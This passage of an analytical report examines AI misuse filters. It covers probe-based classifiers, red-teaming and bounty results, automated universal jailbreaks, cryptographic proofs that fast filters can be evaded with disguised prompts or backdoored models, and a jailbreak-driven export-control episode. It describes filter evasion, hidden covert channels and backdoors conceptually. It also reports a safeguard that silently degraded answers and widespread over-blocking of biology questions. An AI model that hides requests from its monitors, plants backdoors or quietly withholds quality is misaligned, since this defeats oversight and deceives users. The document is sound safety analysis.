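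A probe is also fitted to a particular model, but it may still work after the model is updated. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes trained on base models from four families kept similar accuracy on two successors of each. However, the threshold for raising an alarm had to be recalibrated for each new set of prompts.

Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to filter because they resemble ordinary security work. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues tested a cascade in which a probe handles clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests, and a language model judges only the uncertain ones, fewer than a tenth of the total. The cascade made slightly fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of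 the cost, though the margins of error were wide. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the researchers redesigned them. Their methods did little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

### What 1,700 hours of red teaming showed

Anthropic paid red teamers to attack each of its designs, this time with eight questions about weapons. It counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if the red teamers used it to get answers to at least six of them, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to reach that level on all eight.

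| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost (original filters = 100) | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

About 1,736 hours of attacks on the final design produced no universal jailbreak. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. This is a good result, but a jailbreak that answers six or seven of the questions would not count as universal, and it could still help someone a great deal.

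The table is stronger evidence of lower costs than of greater robustness. At the original filters' rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities. Even at that rate, there was about a one in nine chance of finding only one. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns, which makes the comparison less precise.

The bounty scheme also did not attract every capable attacker. Its participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts working outside the scheme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. Software errors can also make a good filter fail. In the prototype's trial, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged the response.

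### A million conversations a day

To measure false positives, Anthropic ran the final design alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic throughout December 2025. The filter flagged 0.05% of queries. In its announcement, Anthropic calls this the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries flagged, which presumably includes some that deserved blocking. They compare it with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the older filters refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on the new design.

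Even if a filter wrongly blocks only 0.05% of harmless conversations, most of its blocks can be mistakes. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and 100 of them are attempts to get help with a weapon. If the filter misses 5% of those, it stops 95 and lets 5 through. It also blocks about 500 harmless conversations, so about 84% of its blocks are mistakes.

The first row below repeats this example, and the others change the assumptions.

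| Harmful share | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Harmful conversations let through | Harmless conversations blocked | Blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 0.05% | 5 | 500 | 84% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 0.38% | 5 | 3,800 | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.5% | 1 | 5,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 0.05% | 0 or 1 | 500 | 98% |

The stricter threshold in the third row might stop four more harmful conversations a day but block 4,500 more harmless ones, more than 1,100 for each extra harmful one stopped. A company might reasonably accept that tradeoff for biological weapons and reject it for something less dangerous.

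A cascade is appealing because it blocks far fewer conversations than the probe would on its own. The probe flags 5.5% of traffic, which at a million conversations a day is 55,000 conversations. The second stage clears nearly all of them.

The filter may wrongly flag a toxicologist's requests every day, but it will hardly ever flag someone who wants help with a cover letter. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

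The miss rate can also be misleading because it is an average, and a determined attacker keeps trying. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, 20 attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, which can make the attacker's chances even better. Once someone has a universal jailbreak, the filter will miss most of what they ask, no matter how well it works against everyone else.

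### Attacks since then

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests companies' safeguards by trying to break them. It has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, though for some models its experts now need longer to find them. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that in AISI's work, the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, as one would expect if companies concentrate their filters on the worst dangers. More capable models weren't much harder to jailbreak than less capable ones, so the improvement seems to come from work on the safeguards themselves.

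In February 2026 the institute announced an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers and against the input filter on OpenAI's GPT-5. According to AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the method took months of expert work to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added defences against it. The announcement doesn't specify which generation of Anthropic's classifiers the institute attacked, so it isn't clear how well the lower-compute design would have held up.

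AISI found it much easier to get past the models' own refusals than past the filters, which agrees with Anthropic's results. It also doubts that better filters alone will solve the problem, and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many conversations. An attack that takes hundreds of thousands of queries is hard to spot in any single query but should stand out in an account's history.

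A company can at least respond quickly to an attack it knows about. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier on Fable 5 blocked one known bypass in over 99% of cases.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the attacks found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one for either model with these attacks would cost more than $14,000.

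These figures cover each product's safeguards as a whole, so they don't isolate the effect of its filters. They also assume an attacker with little expertise. For some models, FAR.AI's own experts increased the number of universal jailbreaks found about tenfold. $14,000 is a lot for a curious amateur but little for a state or a well-funded group. FAR.AI held back some attacks and calls its results "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Testing can't show that a filter has no jailbreaks left, and theorists have proved that some filters can't work.

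## A proof that some filters cannot work

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) used cryptography to prove that, for some models, no fast filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They also described a setting in which no efficient filter can recognise harmful answers. They concluded that intelligence and judgment cannot be separated in a safe AI system. If so, a company could never make a helpful-only model safe by putting a filter in front of it.

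The theorems support a narrower claim. The version presented at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, has a more cautious title, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, and moves the claim about judgment to an appendix.

### Filters, efficiency and indistinguishability

A prompt filter is a program F that takes a prompt *z* and returns 1 to reject it or 0 to pass it to the model. Its makers may have trained it by querying the model, but it runs without access to the model's weights. An output filter takes a prompt and an answer together and likewise returns 1 or 0.

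A filter that rejected every prompt would be safe but useless, so Ball and colleagues require the filter to accept nearly all the innocent prompts generated by G, a program that imitates ordinary users.

In computer science, a program is usually called efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. This is the standard for output filters here, so they can run for longer than the model. The main theorem about prompt filters covers only filters much faster than the model. If the model takes *t* steps per token, the filter must finish in far fewer than *t*^ε steps, where ε is fixed between 0 and 1. If ε = ½ and the model takes a million steps per token, the filter must take far fewer than a thousand.

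Two sources of prompts are computationally indistinguishable if no program within the time limit can tell them apart, although a slower program might. If G′ is a source of harmful prompts, this means that for every such filter F

|Pr[F(*z*) = 1 when *z* comes from G] − Pr[F(*z*) = 1 when *z* comes from G′]| ≤ δ

where δ is a small number that shrinks as the cryptography gets stronger. In practice, the filter rejects harmful prompts about as often as ordinary ones. If it blocks one ordinary prompt in 2,000, it will block roughly one harmful prompt in 2,000.

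### The two theorems

The theorem on prompt filters starts with any model M and any innocent source G whose prompts are varied enough. It states that there is a modified model M′ and a harmful source G′ with three properties:

- A prompt that G′ makes from a harmful request gets almost the same answers from M′ as the open request would get from M.
- M′ treats nearly all ordinary prompts exactly as M does.
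- No filter within the time limit can distinguish the prompts of G′ from those of G.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to make, but solving one takes a set number of steps that must be done in order, so extra computers don't help. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the best-known kind in 1996. Nobody has proved that it can't be solved faster, though decades of experience suggest that ordinary computers can't do so. A quantum computer would break it. Newer puzzles may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof works with those.

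The proof works because a filter weaker than the model can't decode every prompt the model can. G′ hides the harmful request so that finding it takes more steps than the filter can run. The filter therefore can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one, but M′ can run long enough to recover the request and answer it. The innocent prompts have to be varied because a request can't be hidden if the source produces only a few different prompts.

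In two further versions of the theorem, even polynomial-time filters that are slower than the model fail. These versions need weaker cryptographic assumptions, but the model must either share a secret key with the attacker or have a public key that the attacker uses. Another result extends the argument to filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them.

For output filters, Ball and colleagues consider answers whose harm is hard to judge, because a filter for easily recognised harm would be trivial to build. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. A harmfulness measure H assigns each answer a number, with 0 for harmless. H represents what eventually happens in the world, and neither the model nor the filter has access to it.

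The theorem states that for every model M and prompt *x*, there is a model M′ and a measure of harm H′ such that M′ gives answers that are harmful under H′, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from M's answers to *x*. M′ takes about as long to run as M. This proof also relies on time-lock puzzles.

Judging a business plan is difficult, but the proof uses an artificial measure of harm. H′ counts an answer as harmful when it detects a message that M′ has hidden there. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, describe this as a covert channel between the model and the measure. They argue that it contradicts their own requirement that a system give acceptable answers when nobody is attacking it. The theorem therefore has little bearing on a plainly written recipe for a nerve agent, which an expert can recognise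 by reading it. It is more relevant to a disguised answer that the user can decode and the filter can't.

The output theorem also gives little support for building judgment into the model. If nobody can tell whether a business plan will do harm until someone carries it out, a model with excellent judgment can't tell either.

### From some models to deployed ones

The result shows that for every honest model someone could construct a malicious replacement, M′, though no one has deployed such a model. *Lecture 18*, the notes by Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) on Gluch's April 2026 lecture at MIT, states explicitly that the result doesn't show an arbitrary deployed model to be open to jailbreaks. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore goes too far in saying that the results should hold for any filter-based system.

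Ball and colleagues argue that one bad model is enough for their proof, because a filter imposed by an outside body has to work whatever model is behind it. This is a good argument when a regulator has to filter a model it can't inspect or trust, but a much weaker one for a company like Anthropic, which trains both the model and the filter and needs the filter to work only for that model.

They also warn against dismissing artificial examples. Cryptographers have often seen contrived weaknesses turn into real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. The theorem inspired a practical attack within months, which Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues published in October 2025. The attack exploits the difference in power between filter and model, and it obtained forbidden answers from versions of Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat.

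Ball and colleagues then tested the idea on two small open filters, using 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the plain prompts and between 66% and 88% when the researchers disguised them in various ways. ShieldGemma let through 79% of the plain prompts and between 78% and 92% of the disguised ones. The results for Llama Guard fit the theory well. ShieldGemma missed so many plain prompts that its failures mostly show that it is a weak filter. We can infer little from either result about the stronger production filters that took red teamers far longer to get past.

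The October attack is also a problem for the claim about judgment. According to Ball and colleagues, it got past safeguards both inside and outside the models. The models could recover the hidden requests and had safety training, but they answered anyway, so having intelligence and judgment in the same weights didn't ensure that they used both.

### A stronger filter, or one that looks inside

The main theorem doesn't cover a filter as capable as the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald give three reasons for leaving this case out. If such a filter were trustworthy, people could use it instead of the model. It would also be as hard to make safe as the model. Finally, nobody can determine whether it would resist attacks without knowing more about how the model works inside, and an attacker might still fool it with prompts designed to do so.

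These results don't show that a strong, separate filter would fail. Villa and colleagues consider a system in which a "creative" component proposes answers and a "boring" one, of similar complexity, accepts or rejects them. They prove that if each component is secure for its own task, the combination is secure for both. The proof assumes the filter is secure, which is the hardest part to achieve, but it describes a system whose judgment is separate from its intelligence. Together with the theorem of Ball and colleagues, it suggests that judgment can't take far less computation than intelligence, but this doesn't mean the two are inseparable.

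Ball and colleagues conclude that the computation used for safety must match or exceed that used for capability, but their theorem excludes only filters that take far fewer than *t*^ε steps. In the earlier example, it would exclude a filter that took 100 steps but not one that took 10,000, which is still only 1% of the model's million. A stronger assumption about time-lock puzzles might narrow the gap, but the published theorem doesn't establish that safety needs as much computation as capability. The theorem also counts steps that have to happen in sequence, so a filter's share of the total computation isn't quite the right comparison.

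Filters that read the model's internal activity are outside the theorem for another reason. Khatri and colleagues call external filters the best anyone can do without access to the model's internals, but point out that such filters have no access to what happens inside the model. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use probes that read this internal activity. Once a model has worked out a hidden request, that activity may contain some trace of it, even if the probe could never have worked out the request alone. The theorem neither rules out detecting requests this way nor guarantees that it would work.

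Access to the weights wouldn't always be enough. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that a dishonest trainer can plant a hidden weakness, or backdoor, in a large class of networks. Even someone with all the weights and unlimited computing power can't reliably distinguish such a network from an honestly trained one. The backdoor lets the trainer take any input and find a very different one that the network treats as nearly the same. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can do this efficiently.

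Bogdanov and colleagues' proof applies to networks with a fixed, random first layer and limits on how sharply the later layers respond to changes, so it doesn't cover today's language models. It also concerns inspecting the weights, whereas a probe monitors the network as it processes a particular input. The earlier paper *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) suggests that detection isn't always necessary. It includes a way to "immunize" a model by removing a backdoor's effect while the model runs.

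Ball and colleagues recommend that government auditors have access to the internals of AI models. This is sensible, because an auditor who can only send prompts to an untrusted model is in the position their theorem describes. But these results mean that an auditor with the weights could still miss something a dishonest company had planted in them.

### Filters that are allowed to fail

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider a perfect filter, one that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. For a model that can produce any finite text, they prove that such a filter exists if and only if the rule for what is forbidden is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a text breaks it. A ban on certain phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would do something harmful when run is generally undecidable,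 and any filter that blocks all such programs will also block infinitely many harmless texts.

If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect filter exists in principle, because a finite list could contain every forbidden text, but the list would be far too long to use. Amer and colleagues classify the work of Ball and colleagues as a result about the computation a filter needs in this setting, because it shows that an efficient filter may not exist even where a perfect one does.

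The paper's theorem sets no minimum on the average error rate. A filter could make infinitely many mistakes, but so rarely that it is still very useful. The paper recommends that safety rules specify a tolerated error rate, the expected use and the kind of attacker, instead of demanding that a system never produce a given output.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tested whether filtering leaves a minimum rate of harmful outputs. They put filters around a range of current models and increased the number of queries each filter could make. Harmful outputs became less common, then levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter. However, they identified harm mainly by keywords, so some of the remaining outputs may have been harmless text that contained those keywords. Their "white-box-inspired" filter relied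 partly on the length of answers and signs of confidence, and didn't read the models' internals.

Dutt and colleagues also argue that safety training usually makes harmful answers less likely but not impossible. Safety training therefore also fails if the standard is a guarantee of no harmful answers.

A filter that only makes attacks harder can still be worth having. It wouldn't do even that for M′, because G′ needs about as little computation as G to produce its prompts. But the theorem can't be used to estimate how hard it would be to attack a model that nobody has rigged. A company has to rely on red teaming for that estimate, despite the limits of red teaming.

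### A model with no judgment of its own

The first property of M′ shows what is at stake for a helpful-only model. If *z* is the disguised form of a harmful request *m*, then

M′(*z*) ≈ M(*m*)

so the attacker gets roughly the answer that M would have given to the open request with no filter present. If M would have refused, M′ refuses as well. If M is a helpful-only model, M′ gives the full answer. In the worst case, the filter contributes nothing and the only protection left is whatever M learned in safety training. That protection may be thin, since *m* can itself be a jailbreak, but a helpful-only model doesn't have even that much.

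The proof is a good reason not to rely solely on a filter that uses little computation to keep a powerful model safe, especially a model its users can't inspect. It is a weaker argument against using a separate AI as a guard. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals and could check the actions of other systems. Ball and colleagues object that such a guard would have to be as intelligent as the system it checked, so people might as well use the guard and drop the untrusted system. But people may want an agent that acts, which the guard isn't meant to do. Running both could be reasonable if the guard is easier to trust.

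The theorems also don't rule out safeguards that work without interpreting text. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on a specified set of actions if it sees every action a program is about to take and can stop each one. A company could use such a monitor to keep an agent from deleting files or opening network connections. The monitor wouldn't stop a person from following harmful instructions that the model wrote.

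## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model released under two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with filters for cybersecurity, biology and a few other subjects. Anthropic lifted some of those filters for Claude Mythos 5 and offered it only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Three days later the US government put the two under export controls because researchers had found a way past Fable's cyber filters, and Anthropic withdrew both models for almost three weeks.

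Anthropic was at first unwilling to sell a model this capable to the public. In April it released the first such model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that the company made wider access conditional on better safeguards, and that the public version followed in less than three months. Mythos 5 was at least as capable as the Preview, so the case for a public release depended on the new filters. In the month before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards.

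### What happens to a blocked request

The launch filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a new model on another model's answers). Anthropic worried that a distilled copy could spread nearly the same abilities without the safeguards. The Claude apps showed users a notice whenever the fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, had answered instead. Developers using Anthropic's API got a refusal with a stated reason, unless they had set up a fallback.

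With a fallback model, a programmer whose harmless question sets off the cyber filter still gets an answer from a good model, so the company can use a broader filter. This is safe only if the fallback model can't do the dangerous work itself. In a test of attacks on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 with its filters off produced a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) in 88.4% of 250 attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 already did.

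However, Opus 4.8 is much easier to jailbreak than Fable 5. Anthropic built an automated attacker from a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7 and had it try to get several models to complete short hacking tasks. The attacker succeeded on 57% of the tasks with Opus 4.8 and its usual safeguards, but on only 5% with Fable 5. Requests that fall back to Opus 4.8 therefore reach a less skilled model with weaker defences. This is acceptable while the difference in skill is as large as in the Firefox test, but Anthropic has to check whether it still is whenever it picks a better fallback model.

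The cyber filters don't always act immediately. In ExploitBench, another test of browser attacks, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. One of the outside testers, 10a Labs, found that the filters detected the overall pattern of an attack once enough pieces had appeared together. Detecting the pattern helps distinguish an attack from ordinary programming, but an agent may complete part of the attack before the filters flag it.

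One safeguard originally had no fallback. Anthropic didn't want to speed up other developers of advanced AI, so it made Fable 5 less effective at AI development work without telling the user. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The software developer Willison (2026) believed it was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions. A user who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the safeguard was the cause. On 11 June Anthropic switched to a visible fallback for these requests too.

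Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to both models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. It can use these records to look for attacks spread over many requests. It promised to delete the data after the 30 days in almost all cases, to log all human access to it, and not to train models on it. Businesses with confidential data have to accept this policy to use the models.

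### What Mythos 5 still refuses

Mythos 5 has the same safety training as Fable 5, so it is not a helpful-only model. When Anthropic sent harmful requests in seven languages, Mythos 5 responded harmlessly to 97.09% of them and Fable 5 to 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error. Mythos 5 ran without filters in this test, so its refusals came from its training.

That training restrains the model much less in cybersecurity. The same model that refused nearly all of those harmful requests also built Firefox exploits in almost nine out of ten attempts in a test. A model can't refuse all such work, because defenders also write exploits to prove that a flaw is real. The public's access to this ability therefore depended mostly on the filters, while Mythos users' access depended on vetting.

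Glasswing partners received a version without the cyber filters. Anthropic planned a separate programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry filters but keep the cyber filters.

### The safety margin

Fable's cyber filters block clearly harmful requests, such as requests for a chain of exploits. They also block ambiguous ones, such as requests to find vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders make. Finally, they block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

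A simplified calculation shows why a company might block requests it believes to be harmless. Suppose the filter gives each request a score for how dangerous it looks. Let *s* be the score a request deserves, *T* the lowest score the company really wants to block, and *m* the width of the margin, so that the filter blocks everything above *T* − *m*. To get a dangerous request through, a jailbreak has to lower its apparent score by at least

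*d* = (*s* − *T*) + *m*

If *T* is 70 and *m* is 20, the filter blocks everything that scores above 50. A dangerous request that should score 80 then needs a disguise that lowers its score by 30 points, whereas 10 would have been enough without the margin. But the filter also blocks a debugging question that should score 55. Someone who lowers that question's score by five points has technically jailbroken the model but gained nothing dangerous. Anthropic classifies the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as this minor kind. The margin gives much less protection against a universal jailbreak, which can make very dangerous requests look innocent.

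Tests before the launch had suggested that a serious jailbreak would be hard to find. Anthropic announced that outside bounty hunters had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. But most of that effort went into attacking Opus 4.8 with similar filters, which received about 100,000 attempts, compared with 2,000 for Fable 5. The participants also couldn't use highly automated attacks or rewind a conversation after a block.

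Professional testers got further. The UK's AI Security Institute got answers to single questions about hacking within a few hours. After about two more days, its jailbreaks sometimes got the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, spent five days adapting a technique that then got Opus 4.8, running with Fable's safeguards, to exploit a Firefox flaw. Anthropic had expected the filters to hold for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", so a bypass soon after the launch was not very surprising.

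### From 12 June to 1 July

Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, found the bypass. They prompted Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly met White House officials soon afterwards, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal, the officials decided to cut off access and President Trump approved the decision.

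On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from providing either model to foreign nationals without government approval. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to pull its newest model and had not previously been told of a national security threat. The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of US export controls of its kind.

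The order affected Mythos 5 even though Glasswing partners had always used it without the cyber filters that Amazon's researchers got past. Including it made sense if the government was worried that foreigners could reach the underlying abilities. But the order also took the model away from vetted defenders, while Opus 4.8 stayed on sale.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told officials that the bypass was narrow and didn't defeat the safeguards as a whole. A second Fortune report (2026), published four days after the first, says the officials were unpersuaded and maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, sided with the company. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she calls the government's response "way out of line" with the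 report.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weakest, could produce the one exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave an attacker little that wasn't available elsewhere.

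Comparing the answers in the report is weaker evidence about the technique, because it would understate the danger if the same prompts could have led Fable 5 to do harder work that only a Mythos-class model can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities and gave access only to routine defensive work. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, and the government eventually lifted the controls.

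On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5's return to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new filter aimed at the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The filter blocks the known bypass in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

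The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it can't predict how well the filter would work against the next one. The new filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic's account of the bypass is right, the filter inconveniences ordinary programmers while mostly blocking work that other models will do anyway. Anthropic may still have had little choice, because it needed the government's agreement to sell the model again.

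### Scoring a jailbreak

Part of the trouble was that Anthropic and the government had not agreed on how to measure the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed four criteria, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The last column below is an estimate for the June bypass, based on public accounts of it.

| Criterion | What would score high | The June bypass |
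|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user can do far more than with existing tools, enough to speed up even experts | Low, since weaker models could do the same tasks |
| Breadth | One technique works for many different offensive tasks | Low by Anthropic's account, but hard to check from outside |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try, with little skill | Medium: a simple technique, but one that took a series of prompts |
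| Discoverability | The technique is widely known and available online | Uncertain: specialists found it, but others could rediscover a simple technique |

Anthropic's officials defended the company by stressing that the jailbreak was relatively simple and that other models could do the same. The second point lowers the jailbreak's score for capability gain, but its simplicity raises its score on the last two criteria, because more people could find and use it.

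The result therefore depends on how the scores are combined, and Anthropic's outline gives no formula. Suppose each criterion runs from 0 to 3 and the June bypass gets 0, 1, 2 and 2. Adding the scores gives 5 out of 12, which sounds moderately serious. Multiplying them gives zero, which seems more accurate, since a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools does little harm however easy it is to use. But the zero then depends entirely on the first score, which the company and the officials disagreed about. A shared scale would at least have shown which tests could settle the argument.

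Anthropic intends to use the scores to decide how fast to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is already using to cripple a power grid, it promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It has promised the government early access to new models and their safeguards.

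### Complaints about over-blocking

At launch, Anthropic said the filters triggered a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That is high compared with the 0.05% of queries that its best filter design had flagged in December 2025, even allowing for sessions that contain many queries. Most users rarely saw a block, but Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology queries, so a biologist might hardly ever have got an answer from Fable 5 at work.

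In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad, though he still thought Fable 5 was very obviously the best model available. Anthropic didn't dispute that it was blocking too much. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and would send some legitimate scientific and security work to Opus 4.8. She had no clear timeline for giving additional vetted users access to Mythos 5.

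Anthropic was cautious about biology because it couldn't easily separate dangerous research from useful research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with that work could look much like one for help with a poison. Mythos 5 had also outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

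On 7 August Anthropic announced the change that cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. It had rewritten the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the filter on new examples. People asking about lab results, symptoms or school biology should now get an answer from Fable 5 far more often. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, but now to the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A new Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in the field access to Mythos and other Claude models with looser biology filters.

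Anthropic presents the change as a gain in precision, and much of it probably was, since stopping a weapons programme doesn't require blocking questions about lab results. But the new filter also has a smaller safety margin, so a harmful request needs less disguise to get past it. Anthropic says it checked that the filter still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no figures for how well the new version resists jailbreaks. The 85% figure therefore measures convenience, and the effect on security remains unclear.

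### The November pause

Anthropic defended the broad launch filter by saying that waiting for a better one would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. By November it had decided to accept such delays. On November 30, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), he disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.

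This pause, which has no set end date and lasts until the filters are good enough, is separate from the more widely reported delay in training Anthropic's next model. Anthropic put off the first stage of that training by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and that no specific incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and other projects, and that its current models stayed on sale.

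Amodei's announcement of the release pause doesn't define the standard or identify which filters fell short, so outsiders will struggle to judge when Anthropic has met the standard. The pause is still significant because a company with so much invested in filters found its own inadequate for its next models. It was also costly, as it delayed some launches, and Amodei disclosed it only eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut. He wants legislation that would hold competitors to a similar rule by barring them from training or deploying models above certain levels of ability unless safety and security improve to match.

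The pause covers only general release, so Anthropic could presumably still offer a new model to vetted partners, as it did with Mythos Preview. It can also keep using the model internally without the public filters. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting its use while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

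## Anthropic's contractor platforms: eleven months without biological filters

Before Anthropic's November pause over inadequate filters, its biological filters weren't running at all on one large part of its traffic, which came from the platforms where outside contractors rate Claude's answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these filters, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed it in its *Risk Report* (2026) of 14 August, along with a smaller incident in which contractors used models without permission.

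### One setting, two effects

AI companies train their models partly on the judgments of contractors, who send a model requests and grade or compare its answers. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's platforms during the eleven-month gap and generated around 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the model, so they had much the same access as paying customers, but without the biological filters.

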